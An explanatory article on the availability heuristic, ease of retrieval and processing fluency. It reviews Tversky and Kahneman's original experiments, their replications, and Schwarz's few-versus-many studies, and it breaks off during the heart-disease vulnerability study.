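# The availability heuristic, processing fluency and accessibility in human judgement

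## What do availability, accessibility and fluency mean?

The availability heuristic means judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances of it come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, named it in the early 1970s. It is part of a wider body of research on how people judge how common or risky something is, or whether a claim is true, when they have no figures to consult. People may rely on what they can remember, how hard it was to remember, or how smoothly they can read the claim. Social psychologists, memory researchers and philosophers have all studied the subject, using terms that overlap and in one important case conflict.

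The social psychologist Norbert Schwarz gives an everyday example in *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making* (2004). Someone is asked to name six outstanding new restaurants in Chicago. Two or three come to mind at once, and the person has to search for the rest but eventually completes the list. The person must then judge whether Chicago has many good new restaurants.

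Suppose someone is asked whether a city has many good new places and names six, the last few with difficulty. The names are *accessible content*, meaning the facts, examples or reasons that come to mind when a person makes a judgement. Going by the names alone, the person would lean towards yes, and a longer list would be stronger evidence. But the difficulty of finding the last few might suggest the opposite, since six names should have come quickly if the city were full of good new places. The felt ease or difficulty of bringing content to mind is *ease of retrieval*, which Schwarz also calls an accessibility experience. The same list can therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether the person relies on the names or on how easy they were to recall.

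Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (2002) observed in *Accessibility Revisited* that any recall task gives people two kinds of information: the content they recall and how easily they recall it. Reminding someone of restaurants, for example, changes which names come to mind and also makes them come faster. If the person's judgement then shifts, experimenters can't tell from the shift alone which change caused it. Psychologists have tried to separate the two with the *few-versus-many task*, in which they ask some people to list a few examples and others to list many, and then ask everyone for a judgement. People who list many examples have more content but usually find recall harder.

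*Processing fluency* is the ease with which a person perceives or understands a stimulus in front of them. In a printed restaurant guide, entries in pale grey type take more effort to read than entries in crisp black, though the reader isn't searching memory for a restaurant. Pale type lowers *perceptual fluency*, the ease of making out letters or shapes, as does a blurred picture or a very brief glimpse. *Conceptual fluency* is the ease of grasping what a stimulus means. For example, "grilled salmon" is easier to take in on a fish restaurant's menu than on a bakery's. Researchers can measure fluency by how quickly and accurately people respond, or they can ask people how effortful the task felt.

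Researchers use "fluency" differently. Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman (2024), in *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, count recalling and deciding among the activities that can be fluent, so ease of retrieval is one kind of fluency. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) separates the ease with which an answer comes to mind from the ease of reading the problem. The second, narrower usage is more convenient because it makes clear which kind of ease an experimenter altered.

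*Neglect* means giving a relevant consideration little or no weight because it did not come to mind. For example, a person who eats only downtown may not think of a whole district on the other side of the city when listing restaurants, and will feel no difficulty because they never tried to recall the ones there.

### Heuristics and biases

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard question with an easier one. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) compared the rules people use to judge probability with one they use to judge distance. The more sharply a person sees an object, the closer it looks. This rule mostly works because, within any one scene, more distant objects do look blurrier. But people often overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very clear air. In this literature, a *bias* is an error that goes in the same direction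 whenever the same conditions recur. The term does not refer to prejudice, and it excludes random errors, which tend to cancel out over many judgements.

A year earlier, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) had applied the same thinking to memory in *Availability*, a paper with ten studies. Someone estimating the divorce rate in a town may think of divorces among acquaintances. Someone judging whether a politician will lose an election may think of ways the politician could lose support. An old law of memory holds that repetition strengthens associations. People using the heuristic reason in reverse, inferring from a strong association that something has happened often. They are usually right, but a divorce may also come to mind because it was recent, scandalous or next door, which doesn't make divorce more common in the town.

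Tversky and Kahneman held that a person need not finish searching memory for examples. A sense of how easily they would come is enough for a judgement, much as one can tell that a puzzle is hard without solving it. However, "ease" in their account could mean either a feeling or a quick count of the examples that come to mind in the first few seconds, a mechanism they thought plausible.

### Two meanings of "available"

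Memory researchers were already using the word "availability". Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called information available if it is in a person's memory at all, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cues at hand. If the person listing restaurants has eaten at an excellent Thai place but remembers its name only when someone says "Thai", the name was available all along and became accessible with the cue.

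Their argument for the distinction depends on giving the cues only at the test. If two groups learn the same words in the same way, both have the same words in storage when the test begins. If one group then recalls more because it is given category names as prompts, the other group must have stored words that it could not retrieve. Failure to recall a word is therefore weak evidence that it has been lost from memory.

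In that vocabulary, Tversky and Kahneman's heuristic concerns accessibility. They acknowledged in a 1973 footnote that their use of "availability" did not match some uses in research on verbal learning, and cited Tulving and Pearlstone's paper as one of two examples. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) defined accessibility as the ease with which particular mental contents come to mind, and wrote that the availability heuristic rests on an assessment of accessibility. He said that he and Tversky shared the blame for the "terminological confusion". Abdulla and Woods (2025), in *I did it before, so I can do it again(?)*, still use the older sense, calling an example of past success "available" if the person eventually recalls it, however long they struggle to do so.

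Keeping "availability" for the heuristic's name and using "stored" for what Tulving and Pearlstone called available causes the least confusion. Accessibility then means how readily a person can retrieve stored information at a given moment, which depends on the cues present and on recent use. It is a property of memory, whereas ease of retrieval is a feeling. The two usually occur together, but a person can recall a name instantly without noticing any ease, and a headache can make ordinary recall feel effortful. Kahneman uses accessibility more broadly, to include whatever an observer perceives at a glance, such as the height of a tower of blocks.

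### What people make of the feeling

Ease of retrieval and processing fluency both produce *metacognitive experiences*, feelings about one's own thinking such as ease, effort or familiarity. People can explain the same feeling of difficulty in several ways. The person who struggled to name six restaurants could conclude that Chicago has few, but Schwarz lists other conclusions that would make as much sense: that they have a poor memory for restaurants, lack interest in them, were distracted that day, or know little about Chicago. Each conclusion depends on a *naive theory*, an everyday belief about why thinking feels easy or hard. The availability heuristic relies on the theory that when there are many of something, it is easy to think of some.

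Naive theories are mostly true as generalisations, and errors arise when people apply them to cases in which something else caused the difficulty. Schwarz proposes that the question a person is answering usually determines which theory they apply. Someone who struggles to name good new restaurants will conclude that there are few if asked about the city, but that their memory is poor if asked about their memory. Once a person has explained the difficulty in one way, it stops influencing their other judgements. Someone who has decided that Chicago has few good new restaurants has no further reason to blame their memory.

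Difficulty recalling examples also tells people little about a subject they know they are ignorant of. Most people outside Spain would struggle to name famous matadors, but Schwarz and colleagues point out that nobody should infer from this that there are none. Schwarz argues that such inferences are largely automatic, so a word that is easy to read simply feels familiar.

*Misattribution* is assigning a feeling to the wrong cause. It happens unprompted when a person struggles to recall restaurants because of tiredness and concludes that there are few. Experimenters also induce it by supplying an irrelevant cause, for example by playing music during the task and telling people that it interferes with recall. People who believe this can blame the music for their difficulty. If the difficulty had influenced their judgement, that influence should then shrink or vanish, leaving them to rely on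 the six names. By the same logic, recall that feels easy despite the supposed interference should count for more. Schwarz notes that people cannot undo the influence if they have already formed their judgement when they hear about the irrelevant cause.

### How to read the results

In their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported that experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples and grossly overestimated how often results would replicate. The few-versus-many task has since replicated poorly in large studies, so the figures from these experiments matter a good deal.

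An effect size measures how big a difference is, not whether it is statistically significant. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average. For example, people who list two restaurants might rate the city's supply at 6 on a ten-point scale, while people who list six rate it at 5. If the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap heavily. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one from the higher-rating group will give the higher rating about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

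The correlation *r* shows how closely two measures are linearly related. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. For two groups of equal size, *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), so a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.24.

Experiments need more participants to detect smaller effects. An experimenter needs 64 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.5, and Abdulla and Woods use this figure to plan their study. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a *d* of 0.2 requires nearly 400 people per group.

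*Publication bias* is the tendency for significant results to be published while null results are not. Researchers usually call a result significant when a difference at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no real effect. With 20 people per group, the observed *d* must be at least about 0.64 to be significant. Suppose the true effect is 0.2, many laboratories run experiments of this size, and only those with a significant result in the expected direction publish. Every published estimate will then be at least three times the true effect. A meta-analysis, which pools many studies into one average, will also overestimate the effect unless the analysts correct for the bias, and the corrections depend on assumptions about which studies were not published.

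*Preregistration* is a partial remedy. Researchers put their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis in a dated record before they collect the data, so they cannot try several analyses and report only the one that worked without saying so. A preregistered study can still be poor, but a large preregistered replication generally deserves more weight than a set of small older experiments that agree with each other.

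*Mediation* means that a cause produces some or all of its effect through an intermediate variable. Tversky and Kahneman called availability a "mediating variable" in this sense because, in their theory, how often something occurs affects its availability, which in turn affects people's estimates of its frequency. In the restaurant case, mediation would mean that a longer list makes the task feel harder and that this feeling lowers the rating. To test this, researchers estimate how much the longer list raises felt difficulty, say by 2 points, and how much each point of difficulty changes the rating among people with lists of the same length, say by −0.3. The product, −0.6, is the indirect effect. If the longer list lowers ratings by 1 point in all, as in the example above, the remaining −0.4 is the direct effect, which felt difficulty does not explain.

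The second estimate is the weak point because experimenters randomly assign the length of the list but not the feeling of difficulty, and people who find recall hard may differ in other ways. Abdulla and Woods, who study how memories of romantic success affect people's hopes, give age as an example. Older people may find such memories harder to retrieve and may also expect less success, so difficulty and low expectations would go together even if neither influenced the other. A stronger test changes the feeling directly while keeping the list the same.

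## What did the first experiments on the availability heuristic show?

The ten studies in Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper had about 1,500 participants, most of them students in Oregon or California or pupils at Israeli high schools. Every question had an answer that could be counted or calculated, so the researchers could tell which way people erred.

Inferring frequency from the strength of an association usually works, because people recall members of large categories faster than members of small ones and imagine likely events more easily than unlikely ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency, such as fame, has strengthened the association, or when they search memory in a way that suits one category better than another.

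Tversky and Kahneman illustrated the danger with a clinician who hears a patient say he is tired of life and wonders whether the patient will attempt suicide. Patients who attempted suicide are easier to remember than patients who were merely depressed. The clinician may therefore think mainly of those who made an attempt, notice that nearly all were severely depressed, and conclude that a severely depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide. Suppose the clinician has treated 200 severely depressed patients, ten of whom attempted suicide, and one other patient who attempted it without being depressed. Ten of the eleven patients who made an attempt were severely depressed, but only ten of the 200 severely depressed patients, or 5 per cent, made an attempt. The case was Tversky and Kahneman's guess about how the heuristic works outside the laboratory, and they ran no experiment on clinicians.

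### Can people tell how much they could recall?

People can use the heuristic only if they can quickly sense how easily instances would come to mind. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman gave 42 students sets of nine letters from which to make words. For each set, half the students had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make in two minutes, while the other half spent two minutes making them. Students made an average of 22.4 words from TAPCERHOB and 1.3 from XUZONLCJM, and the average estimates were 16.0 and 4.9. Across all 16 sets, the correlation between estimated and actual numbers was 0.96.

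Another 28 students did the same with categories such as flowers or Russian novelists, and the correlation between their estimates and the number of examples they named was 0.93. On average, they named 23.7 four-legged animals and 4.1 cities beginning with F.

These correlations compare averages for whole problems, so they show that groups of people know which problems are easy, but not that each person can predict his or her own performance. The estimates were also too high for the hardest problem and too low for the easiest. People might base such estimates on a quick count of the first few instances, since recall starts fast and then slows predictably. But they can also tell fairly well whether they would recognise something they cannot recall, so they may not need to retrieve any instances.

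### Letters in first and third position

Tversky and Kahneman predicted that people would think a random word from an English text is more likely to begin with K than to have K as its third letter. They expected this because words like "king" are easy to find by their first letter, whereas few people can search their memory for words like "make" by the third. A typical text actually contains about twice as many words with K as the third letter as words that begin with K.

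Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 students whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. In words of at least three letters, all five are more common in third position. But 105 students judged the first position more common for most of the letters, while 47 favoured the third. For each letter, the median estimate was that it appeared first twice as often as third. The bias remained when different people judged the two positions, and paying for accuracy made no difference.

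This result, which textbooks have repeated for decades, rests on a peculiar choice of letters. Of the 20 English consonants, 12 are more common in first position. A person who knew only that would reasonably answer "first" for any consonant, and would get all five of these wrong without trying to recall any words. Tversky and Kahneman also did not measure how easily their participants could think of the words.

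Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?*, addressed both problems by testing German speakers on 13 letters, including vowels, and comparing first with second position. To measure availability, they gave 131 students ten seconds to write down words with a given letter in a given position. The students produced more words when the letter came first, about 60 per cent of the total for a typical letter. Another 20 students, asked to say a single word as fast as they could, were also faster when the letter came first. Tversky and Kahneman were right that first letters make words easier to find. If people judged frequency by that ease, they should have rated nearly every letter as more common in first position.

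They did not. The researchers asked 390 Munich students about one letter each, and the typical estimates for C, R, N and L, which are more common in second position in German, all came out below half. Estimates followed the true order of the letters fairly closely, but people overestimated low proportions and underestimated high ones. Sedlmeier and colleagues had predicted this with a simple formula:

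estimate = actual − 0.7 × (actual − 50)

Both figures are percentages of first-position occurrences, and the 0.7 comes from a 1953 study of how often people thought each letter occurred. In German, about 20 per cent of R's occurrences in the first two positions are in the first, so the formula gives an estimate of 41 per cent. In the Munich study, the correlation-type effect size for this *regressed-frequencies* account was 0.65, compared with 0.35 for the number of words produced and 0.45 for the speed of producing one. In a further study, 77 students in Salzburg first spent 90 seconds listing words for each of several letters and positions, which should have encouraged them to rely on recall. Their estimates for first position rose slightly, but the order of the letters stayed the same.

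But regression alone cannot explain the 1973 result. By this formula, a person who had registered that K comes first in a third of cases would estimate 45 per cent, which is too high but still below half. Tversky and Kahneman's participants estimated 67 per cent. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggested that those participants may have counted words of one or two letters, which the instructions excluded, though few such words contain any of the five letters. They also acknowledged that "availability" is a vague term and that they had not tested every version of it.

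The English evidence is more mixed than either account suggests. Sedlmeier and colleagues reanalysed a small English study of ten consonants by the psychologist Peter White. His participants correctly judged that five of the consonants were more common in first position and that N, R and V were more common in third. They were wrong only about K and L, which are also more common in third position.

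*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) put the original five letters to a much larger sample of 3,088 people, comprising students from 20 North American universities and people recruited online. Of these, 1,612 (52 per cent) favoured the first position for most of the letters, compared with 69 per cent in 1973. The effect size *d* fell from 0.82 to 0.09. The results for single letters look much like White's. A majority wrongly chose the first position for K and L, a majority correctly chose the third for N, and people divided about evenly on R and V.

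The strong, general bias described in textbooks has therefore not held up, although people still tend to misjudge K and L. The new figures also don't show that people know where letters fall, since the right answer was "third" for all five letters and about half the participants got most of them wrong.

Ebersole and colleagues also asked for ratios and reported a larger bias towards the first position on that measure (*d* = 0.50). An online atlas of replications lists the 1973 paper by Tversky and Kahneman as successfully replicated because of this figure, but the figure is hard to rely on. Ebersole and colleagues describe the answers as the number of times a letter appears in first position for every ten times it appears in third, and their formula gives a negative score when a person's average is below ten. A negative score should mean that the person thought the *third* position more common,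 but they interpret it as favouring the first. Either the description or the interpretation must be wrong, so people's simple choice between the two positions is the better evidence.

Letters may also be an unusual case, since readers see them constantly. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) asked participants which of two risks kills more people. Recall and regressed frequencies predicted their answers about equally well.

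### Paths and committees

In other studies, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how many combinations a rule allows. One study used two arrangements of crosses. Arrangement A had three rows of eight crosses, and arrangement B had nine rows of two. A path runs from the top row to the bottom through exactly one cross in each row. Both arrangements contain 512 paths (8 × 8 × 8 for A and 2⁹ for B), but 46 of 54 people thought that A contained more, and the median estimates were 40 for A and 18 for B.

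Tversky and Kahneman explained the error by how easily people can picture the paths. Eight separate vertical paths are visible at once in A and only two in B. Paths in A are also shorter, and they are easier to tell apart because two paths share an eighth of their crosses on average, compared with half in B. This explanation is plausible, but A also has more crosses than B (24 against 18), so anyone who judged by the number of crosses would make the same mistake without picturing any paths.

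In the committee problem, 118 pupils in four groups estimated how many different committees of various sizes could be formed from ten people. There are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight, because choosing two members is the same as choosing the eight who are left out. The number peaks at 252 for committees of five. The pupils' estimates, however, fell as the committees grew. People can readily split ten people into five separate pairs, but any two committees of eight share at least six members and are hard to keep apart in the mind. Estimates also fell as the number of stops rose when 178 pupils estimated how many ways a bus could stop at some of ten stations.

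People underestimated all of these totals except those for committees of two and patterns of two stops. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people extrapolate from whatever they see or calculate first, and tested this with a multiplication problem that involves no examples. They gave pupils five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 but only 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Someone working from left to right reaches a large number sooner in the descending version. The difference supports the idea that people extrapolate, but the pupils extrapolated from the start of a calculation, so it is not evidence about ease of recall.

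### One problem in two forms

In another study, Tversky and Kahneman posed the same probability problem in two ways. The path version showed a grid of six rows, each with five X's and one O. A path again takes one symbol from each row. Participants estimated the percentage of paths that contain six X's and no O, five X's and one O, and so on down to no X's and six O's.

There are six choices in each of six rows, so the grid contains 6⁶ = 46,656 paths. A path with six X's has five options in every row:

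5⁶ = 15,625 paths, or a probability of (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.335

A path with five X's and one O has only one option in the row where it takes the O, and five in each of the others. That gives 5⁵ = 3,125 paths for each possible position of the O. The O could be in any of the six rows:

6 × 5⁵ = 18,750 paths, or a probability of 6 × (1/6) × (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.402

Paths with five X's and one O are therefore the most common. But 54 of 73 participants judged paths with six X's to be more common, and only 13 chose correctly. In another group, 38 of 50 Stanford undergraduates made the same mistake even when offered a one-dollar bonus for a correct answer.

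In the card version, six players each receive a card from a well-shuffled deck in which five-sixths of the cards carry an X and the rest an O. Participants estimated the percentage of rounds in which all six players receive an X, five do, and so on. With a large deck, the probabilities are the same as for the paths. With a small deck, five X's becomes even more likely, so the correct choice does not change. Of 82 people, 71 (87 per cent) correctly judged five X's and one O to be more common than six X's, compared with 18 per cent who chose correctly for the paths.

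Tversky and Kahneman argued that the grid makes people imagine individual paths, and a path of X's is the easiest to trace because X's outnumber O's in every row. The card problem states the proportion of X's but gives no individual cases to picture, so people look for the result that most resembles the deck. Tversky and Kahneman called this rule of thumb *representativeness*. People choose five X's and one O because it matches the deck's proportions exactly. On this view, most people who solved the card problem did so without calculating.

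The contrast is strong evidence that the form of a problem changes how people answer it. It is weaker evidence that ease was the reason in the path version, because nobody measured how easily participants could trace each type of path. Participants could also have chosen wrongly for another reason. The all-X pattern accounts for 15,625 paths, while any one arrangement with a single O, such as an O in the third row, accounts for 3,125. A person who compared the all-X pattern with one such arrangement, forgetting that there are six, would choose six X's however easy or hard the paths were to trace.

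### Words that go together

When people are asked how often something appeared in a list, they may judge by how strongly they associate it with the list. Memory researchers had already found that a repeated word seems more frequent if its repetitions are spread out, and that words people say aloud seem more frequent than words they read silently. Spacing out the repetitions and saying a word aloud both make it easier to remember.

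The psychologist Loren Chapman had found something similar with pairs. He warned people that they would have to report how often each pair of words occurred, then showed them a list in which every word from one set appeared equally often with every word from another. They still thought they had seen "lion–tiger" more often than "lion–eggs". Chapman called this an *illusory correlation*, a link that people believe they have observed between things that did not go together unusually often. In later work with Jean Chapman, he gave people with no clinical training drawings supposedly made by psychiatric patients, together with the patients' symptoms. The participants thought that suspicious patients had often drawn peculiar eyes. Clinicians who used the drawing test believed the same, without good evidence. The illusion persisted even when the symptom and the drawing appeared together less often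 than expected by chance.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how often two things have occurred together by how strongly one brings the other to mind. To test this, they played students a recording of word pairs. Each final word appeared in a related pair, such as "knife–fork" or "gown–clown", and in an unrelated one, such as "head–fork". Both pairs occurred equally often, either twice or three times. Then 30 students received a list of the first words and tried to write down the word that had followed each. They succeeded about twice as often with related pairs. Another 68 judged how often each pair had occurred and gave higher figures for the related pairs.

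Another study used 16 pairs of personality traits, half related, such as "selfish–greedy", and half unrelated, such as "humble–messy". Each pair appeared one to four times in the recording. Students given the first trait recalled the second for 41 per cent of related pairs and 19 per cent of unrelated ones. A separate group rated how likely they would have been to recall each trait, and their ratings correlated at 0.84 with the first group's recall. A third group overestimated the frequency of related pairs relative to unrelated ones, as predicted.

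The bias in this last group was slight, however. Related pairs were more than twice as easy to recall, but the judgements of frequency were generally accurate, so something besides ease of association must have informed them. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that people have other methods of judging frequency. In some circumstances people may keep a rough mental tally, or infer how often an event occurred from what they know about the sequence as a whole.

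### Famous names

The names study came closest to measuring recall and judgement on the same material. Tversky and Kahneman recorded four lists of 39 names, read at a rate of one every two seconds. Two of the lists had 19 famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, such as the senator William Fulbright. The other two had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. In every list, the less famous names outnumbered the famous ones by one.

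Eighty-six people tried to write down the names they had heard. On average, they remembered 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 others. A separate group of 99 judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

This result has held up better than the one about letters. Lewandowsky and Smith (1983), in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances on estimates of category size*, repeated the task with students in Toronto and then tried to change how memorable the obscure names were. On a list in which 57 per cent of the names were famous, students estimated 64 per cent. On a similar list that showed each obscure name three times, they estimated 56 per cent, although the instructions were to count each name only once. Famous names made up 85 per cent of the names students recalled from the first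 list and 61 per cent of those from the second, so recall and judgement moved in the same direction. Telling students beforehand that they would estimate proportions made no difference.

Repeating names is an imperfect way to manipulate memory here, because people who see a name three times may be unable to leave the repeats out of their estimate. In a further experiment with 36 people, Lewandowsky and Smith therefore also made obscure names more noticeable without repeating them. They left the names on the screen for longer and, in one condition, made the colours flash. Estimates shifted in the same direction as with repetition, but by less. Because both ways of helping memory affected the estimates, a side effect of either one is a less plausible explanation.

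However, people weren't simply reporting the proportions they had recalled. Famous names made up 85 per cent of the names they recalled, but they estimated that only 64 per cent of the names on the list were famous. Across all conditions of the 36-person experiment, the correlation between the proportion of famous names in a person's recall and that person's estimate was only 0.24, and within single conditions it was mostly not significant. Lewandowsky and Smith described their argument as "still correlational". In an earlier study, Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff asked people how many countries or kibbutzim have names beginning with various letters, and measured how many such names they could produce and how quickly. These measures predicted people's estimates only some of the time.

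Even if memory does drive the judgement, the names study cannot show whether people rely on how easily names come to mind or on how many they recall, because fame increases both. Someone who has just recalled twelve women and eight men might conclude that there were more women because the women's names came readily, or because twelve is more than eight. Both lead to the same wrong answer, and Tversky and Kahneman's notion of ease covers either. They had also measured availability in the seven-second studies by the number of instances a person could produce, so they had no reason to distinguish between the two.

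To separate the ease of recall from the number of examples recalled, an experimenter has to either make people recall more examples with greater difficulty, as the few-versus-many task does, or keep the task the same and change how people interpret the difficulty. Wänke, Schwarz and Bless (1995), in *The availability heuristic revisited*, took the second approach with the letter problem, giving some of their 28 students a false explanation for how easy or hard the words were to find.

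## Is it the ease of recall or the recalled content that sways judgement?

In *The availability heuristic revisited*, Wänke, Schwarz and Bless told some students that an irrelevant feature of the setting would help them think of words, and told others that it would get in their way. Students who expected help gave the lowest estimates of how common the words were, and those who expected interference gave the highest. This is what we would expect if people rely on the feeling of ease. However, the experiment compared at least three conditions with 28 students, so groups averaged about nine people at most.

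Most earlier experiments, including the study of famous names, could not separate ease of recall from the content recalled. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) point to a similar problem in an experiment by Gabrielcik and Fazio, who showed people words containing the letter T too briefly for them to notice. This raised people's estimates of how common such words are. The exposure may have made T-words feel easier to recall, or people may have recalled more of them.

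The psychologist Shelley Taylor explained in 1982 why this distinction matters. If people judge only by the examples they recall, the availability heuristic is almost a truism, because everyone judges by what comes to mind. It is a substantial claim about the mind only if the feeling of ease itself influences judgement.

### Six examples or twelve

Schwarz and colleagues needed a task in which the recalled examples and the ease of recalling them would lead people to opposite conclusions. In pretests, most students could easily describe eight or nine occasions on which they had behaved in a particular way but found it very hard to describe more than ten. The researchers therefore asked for either six examples, which would be easy to recall, or twelve, which would be hard. This was the first experiment on the question to compare recalling a few examples with recalling many, and later researchers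 copied it hundreds of times.

If the feeling of difficulty affects judgement more than the recalled examples do, people should feel less assertive after trying to recall twelve of their own assertive acts than after recalling six. Trying to recall twelve unassertive acts should make them feel more assertive than recalling six, because people who struggle to find that many may decide that they are not so timid.

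In the first experiment, 40 female students at a German university described either six or twelve situations in which they had behaved assertively and felt at ease, or unassertively and felt insecure. The researchers told them the descriptions were for role-playing exercises in relaxation training. The students then rated their assertiveness, insecurity and anxiety on ten-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score. The students also rated how hard it had been to find the examples. The average difficulty rating was 5.1 for six examples and 7.2 for twelve.

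The second experiment repeated the task with 158 students at a teachers' college, using nine-point scales. These are the average scores in both experiments, with higher numbers meaning more assertive:

| Examples listed | First experiment, assertive acts | First experiment, unassertive acts | Second experiment, assertive acts | Second experiment, unassertive acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
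| 12 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Students who had described six examples of their own assertive or unassertive behaviour rated themselves in line with those examples. Among those who had described twelve, the pattern reversed. In the first experiment, students who had described twelve assertive acts rated themselves one point less assertive than students who had described twelve unassertive ones.

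The first experiment was weak evidence for this pattern. Each group had nine or ten people, and the reversal just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* < 0.07). The published test implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so asking for twelve acts instead of six shifted ratings by about 0.6 standard deviations. With ten people per group, a difference between two groups must be at least about 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. Even if the true pattern was as strong as the observed one, another experiment of that size would detect it only about two times in five. Schwarz and colleagues were little concerned by this weakness because their later experiments repeated the pattern.

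They also reported that students who found it harder to recall assertive acts rated themselves as less assertive (*r* = −0.35, not significant), while students who found it harder to recall unassertive acts rated themselves as more assertive (*r* = 0.66). These correlations could arise even if the feeling of ease had no influence, because an assertive person has more assertive acts to remember, and so would find the task easier, and would also report more assertiveness.

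In the second experiment, the reversal was statistically significant (*p* < 0.02) but smaller, at about half a point in each direction. The score was also less direct, because it combined students' ratings of their own assertiveness with how much they wanted to be more assertive and how interested they were in training.

In the same experiment, the researchers told some students that most people found the task easy, and told others that most found it hard. Students who struggle with a task that everyone finds hard can blame the task, but those who struggle with a supposedly easy one are more likely to blame their own character. The feeling of ease or difficulty should therefore have mattered most to students whose experience seemed unusual. The reversal was clearer among these students, but the difference between them and the others was not significant, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

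Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, treat few-versus-many results as depending on how easy recall is compared with what people expect. On that view, the number requested may partly affect judgement, because a request for twelve examples may suggest that an ordinary assertive person could supply twelve. A student who struggles would then feel that they had fallen short of a standard, which is slightly different from thinking "there can't be many".

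### Giving people something else to blame

In their third experiment, Schwarz and colleagues played music to students during the recall task and led them to believe that it made recall easier or harder. The reversal disappeared. Students who could blame the music for their difficulty rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve assertive acts than after recalling six, so they were basing their ratings on what they recalled.

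The music experiment is better evidence about ease than the other two because it changed only how people could explain the feeling. If twelve-item lists lowered ratings because the last few examples were weak, the music should have made no difference, since those examples would have been just as weak with it playing. The researchers also analysed what students had written and found no sign that the examples got worse as the list grew.

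Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) applied the same idea to people's opinions of their own memory. As Schwarz describes the study, people who recalled twelve childhood events rated their childhood memory as poorer than people who recalled only four. The difference disappeared when the researchers mentioned that most people would find the task difficult, though similar information had no significant effect in the assertiveness experiment.

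Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined the results of 263 few-versus-many studies. They found that, on average, giving participants another explanation for the difficulty of recall clearly reduced the ease-of-retrieval effect and tended to reverse it.

### Changing the feeling and keeping the list

A different approach is to ask everyone for the same number of examples but make recall feel harder for some. Stepper and Strack (1993) asked all participants for six examples of assertive or unassertive behaviour. During recall, some contracted the muscles that produce a light smile, which people associate with ease, and others contracted the muscles that furrow the brow, which people associate with effort. According to Schwarz, smilers rated themselves as more assertive than frowners did after recalling assertive acts, and as less assertive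 after recalling unassertive ones.

The result for unassertive acts is evidence against the explanation that smiling simply cheers people up and improves their opinion of themselves. If it did, smiling should have raised their ratings whatever they recalled. However, the experiment can't show that a frown works by making recall feel hard, because a frown might instead make people doubt what they are thinking, which could produce the same ratings.

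In *Subjective experience versus content of information in the construction of attitude judgments*, Wänke, Bless and Biller (1996) kept the content the same for people who wrote arguments and people who only read them. Some participants wrote either three or seven arguments for or against an issue, such as support for public transport. The researchers then gave each writer's arguments to a second participant, who read them without having to think of any. Psychologists call this a *yoked* design because what happens to one participant determines what another receives.

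The writers' attitudes reflected their arguments when they had produced three, which felt easy, but not when they had produced seven, which felt difficult. Readers were more strongly influenced by seven arguments than by three, so it is very unlikely that the writers of seven were unmoved because their later arguments were poor.

The yoked design rules out the written content as the explanation, but writers and readers may still have had different things in mind. Someone searching for a seventh argument in favour of public transport may think of late buses and crowded trains, thoughts that the reader never sees.

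The marketing researcher Nathan Novemsky and colleagues showed people descriptions of two products and asked how easy it would be to give either two or ten reasons for choosing one of them. People could then choose a product or put off the decision. Schwarz reports that 49 per cent put it off when asked about two reasons, compared with 61 per cent when asked about ten. Since nobody wrote down any reasons, participants had little recalled content to base their decision on. But a question about ten reasons may suggest that a sound choice requires ten, and that alone might make a careful person wait.

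### Men with a family history of heart disease

People can base a judgement on the examples they recall or on how easily those examples came to mind. Rothman and Schwarz (1998), in *Constructing perceptions of vulnerability*, tested whether which one they use depends on how much the subject matters to them. They asked male undergraduates to recall three or eight things they did that increased their risk of heart disease, or three or eight that reduced it. Recalling three was relatively easy, while recalling eight was difficult. The men then rated how vulnerable they were to heart disease.

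*When Thinking Feels Difficult* (Schwarz, 2005) gives the average vulnerability ratings for men with no family history of the disease, who behaved like the students in the assertiveness experiments. Men who recalled eight risky habits averaged 3.1, and those who recalled three averaged 3.9. For protective habits, the averages were 4.3 after recalling eight and 3.1 after recalling three. A man in this group who struggled to think of eight risky habits apparently decided that he didn't have many.

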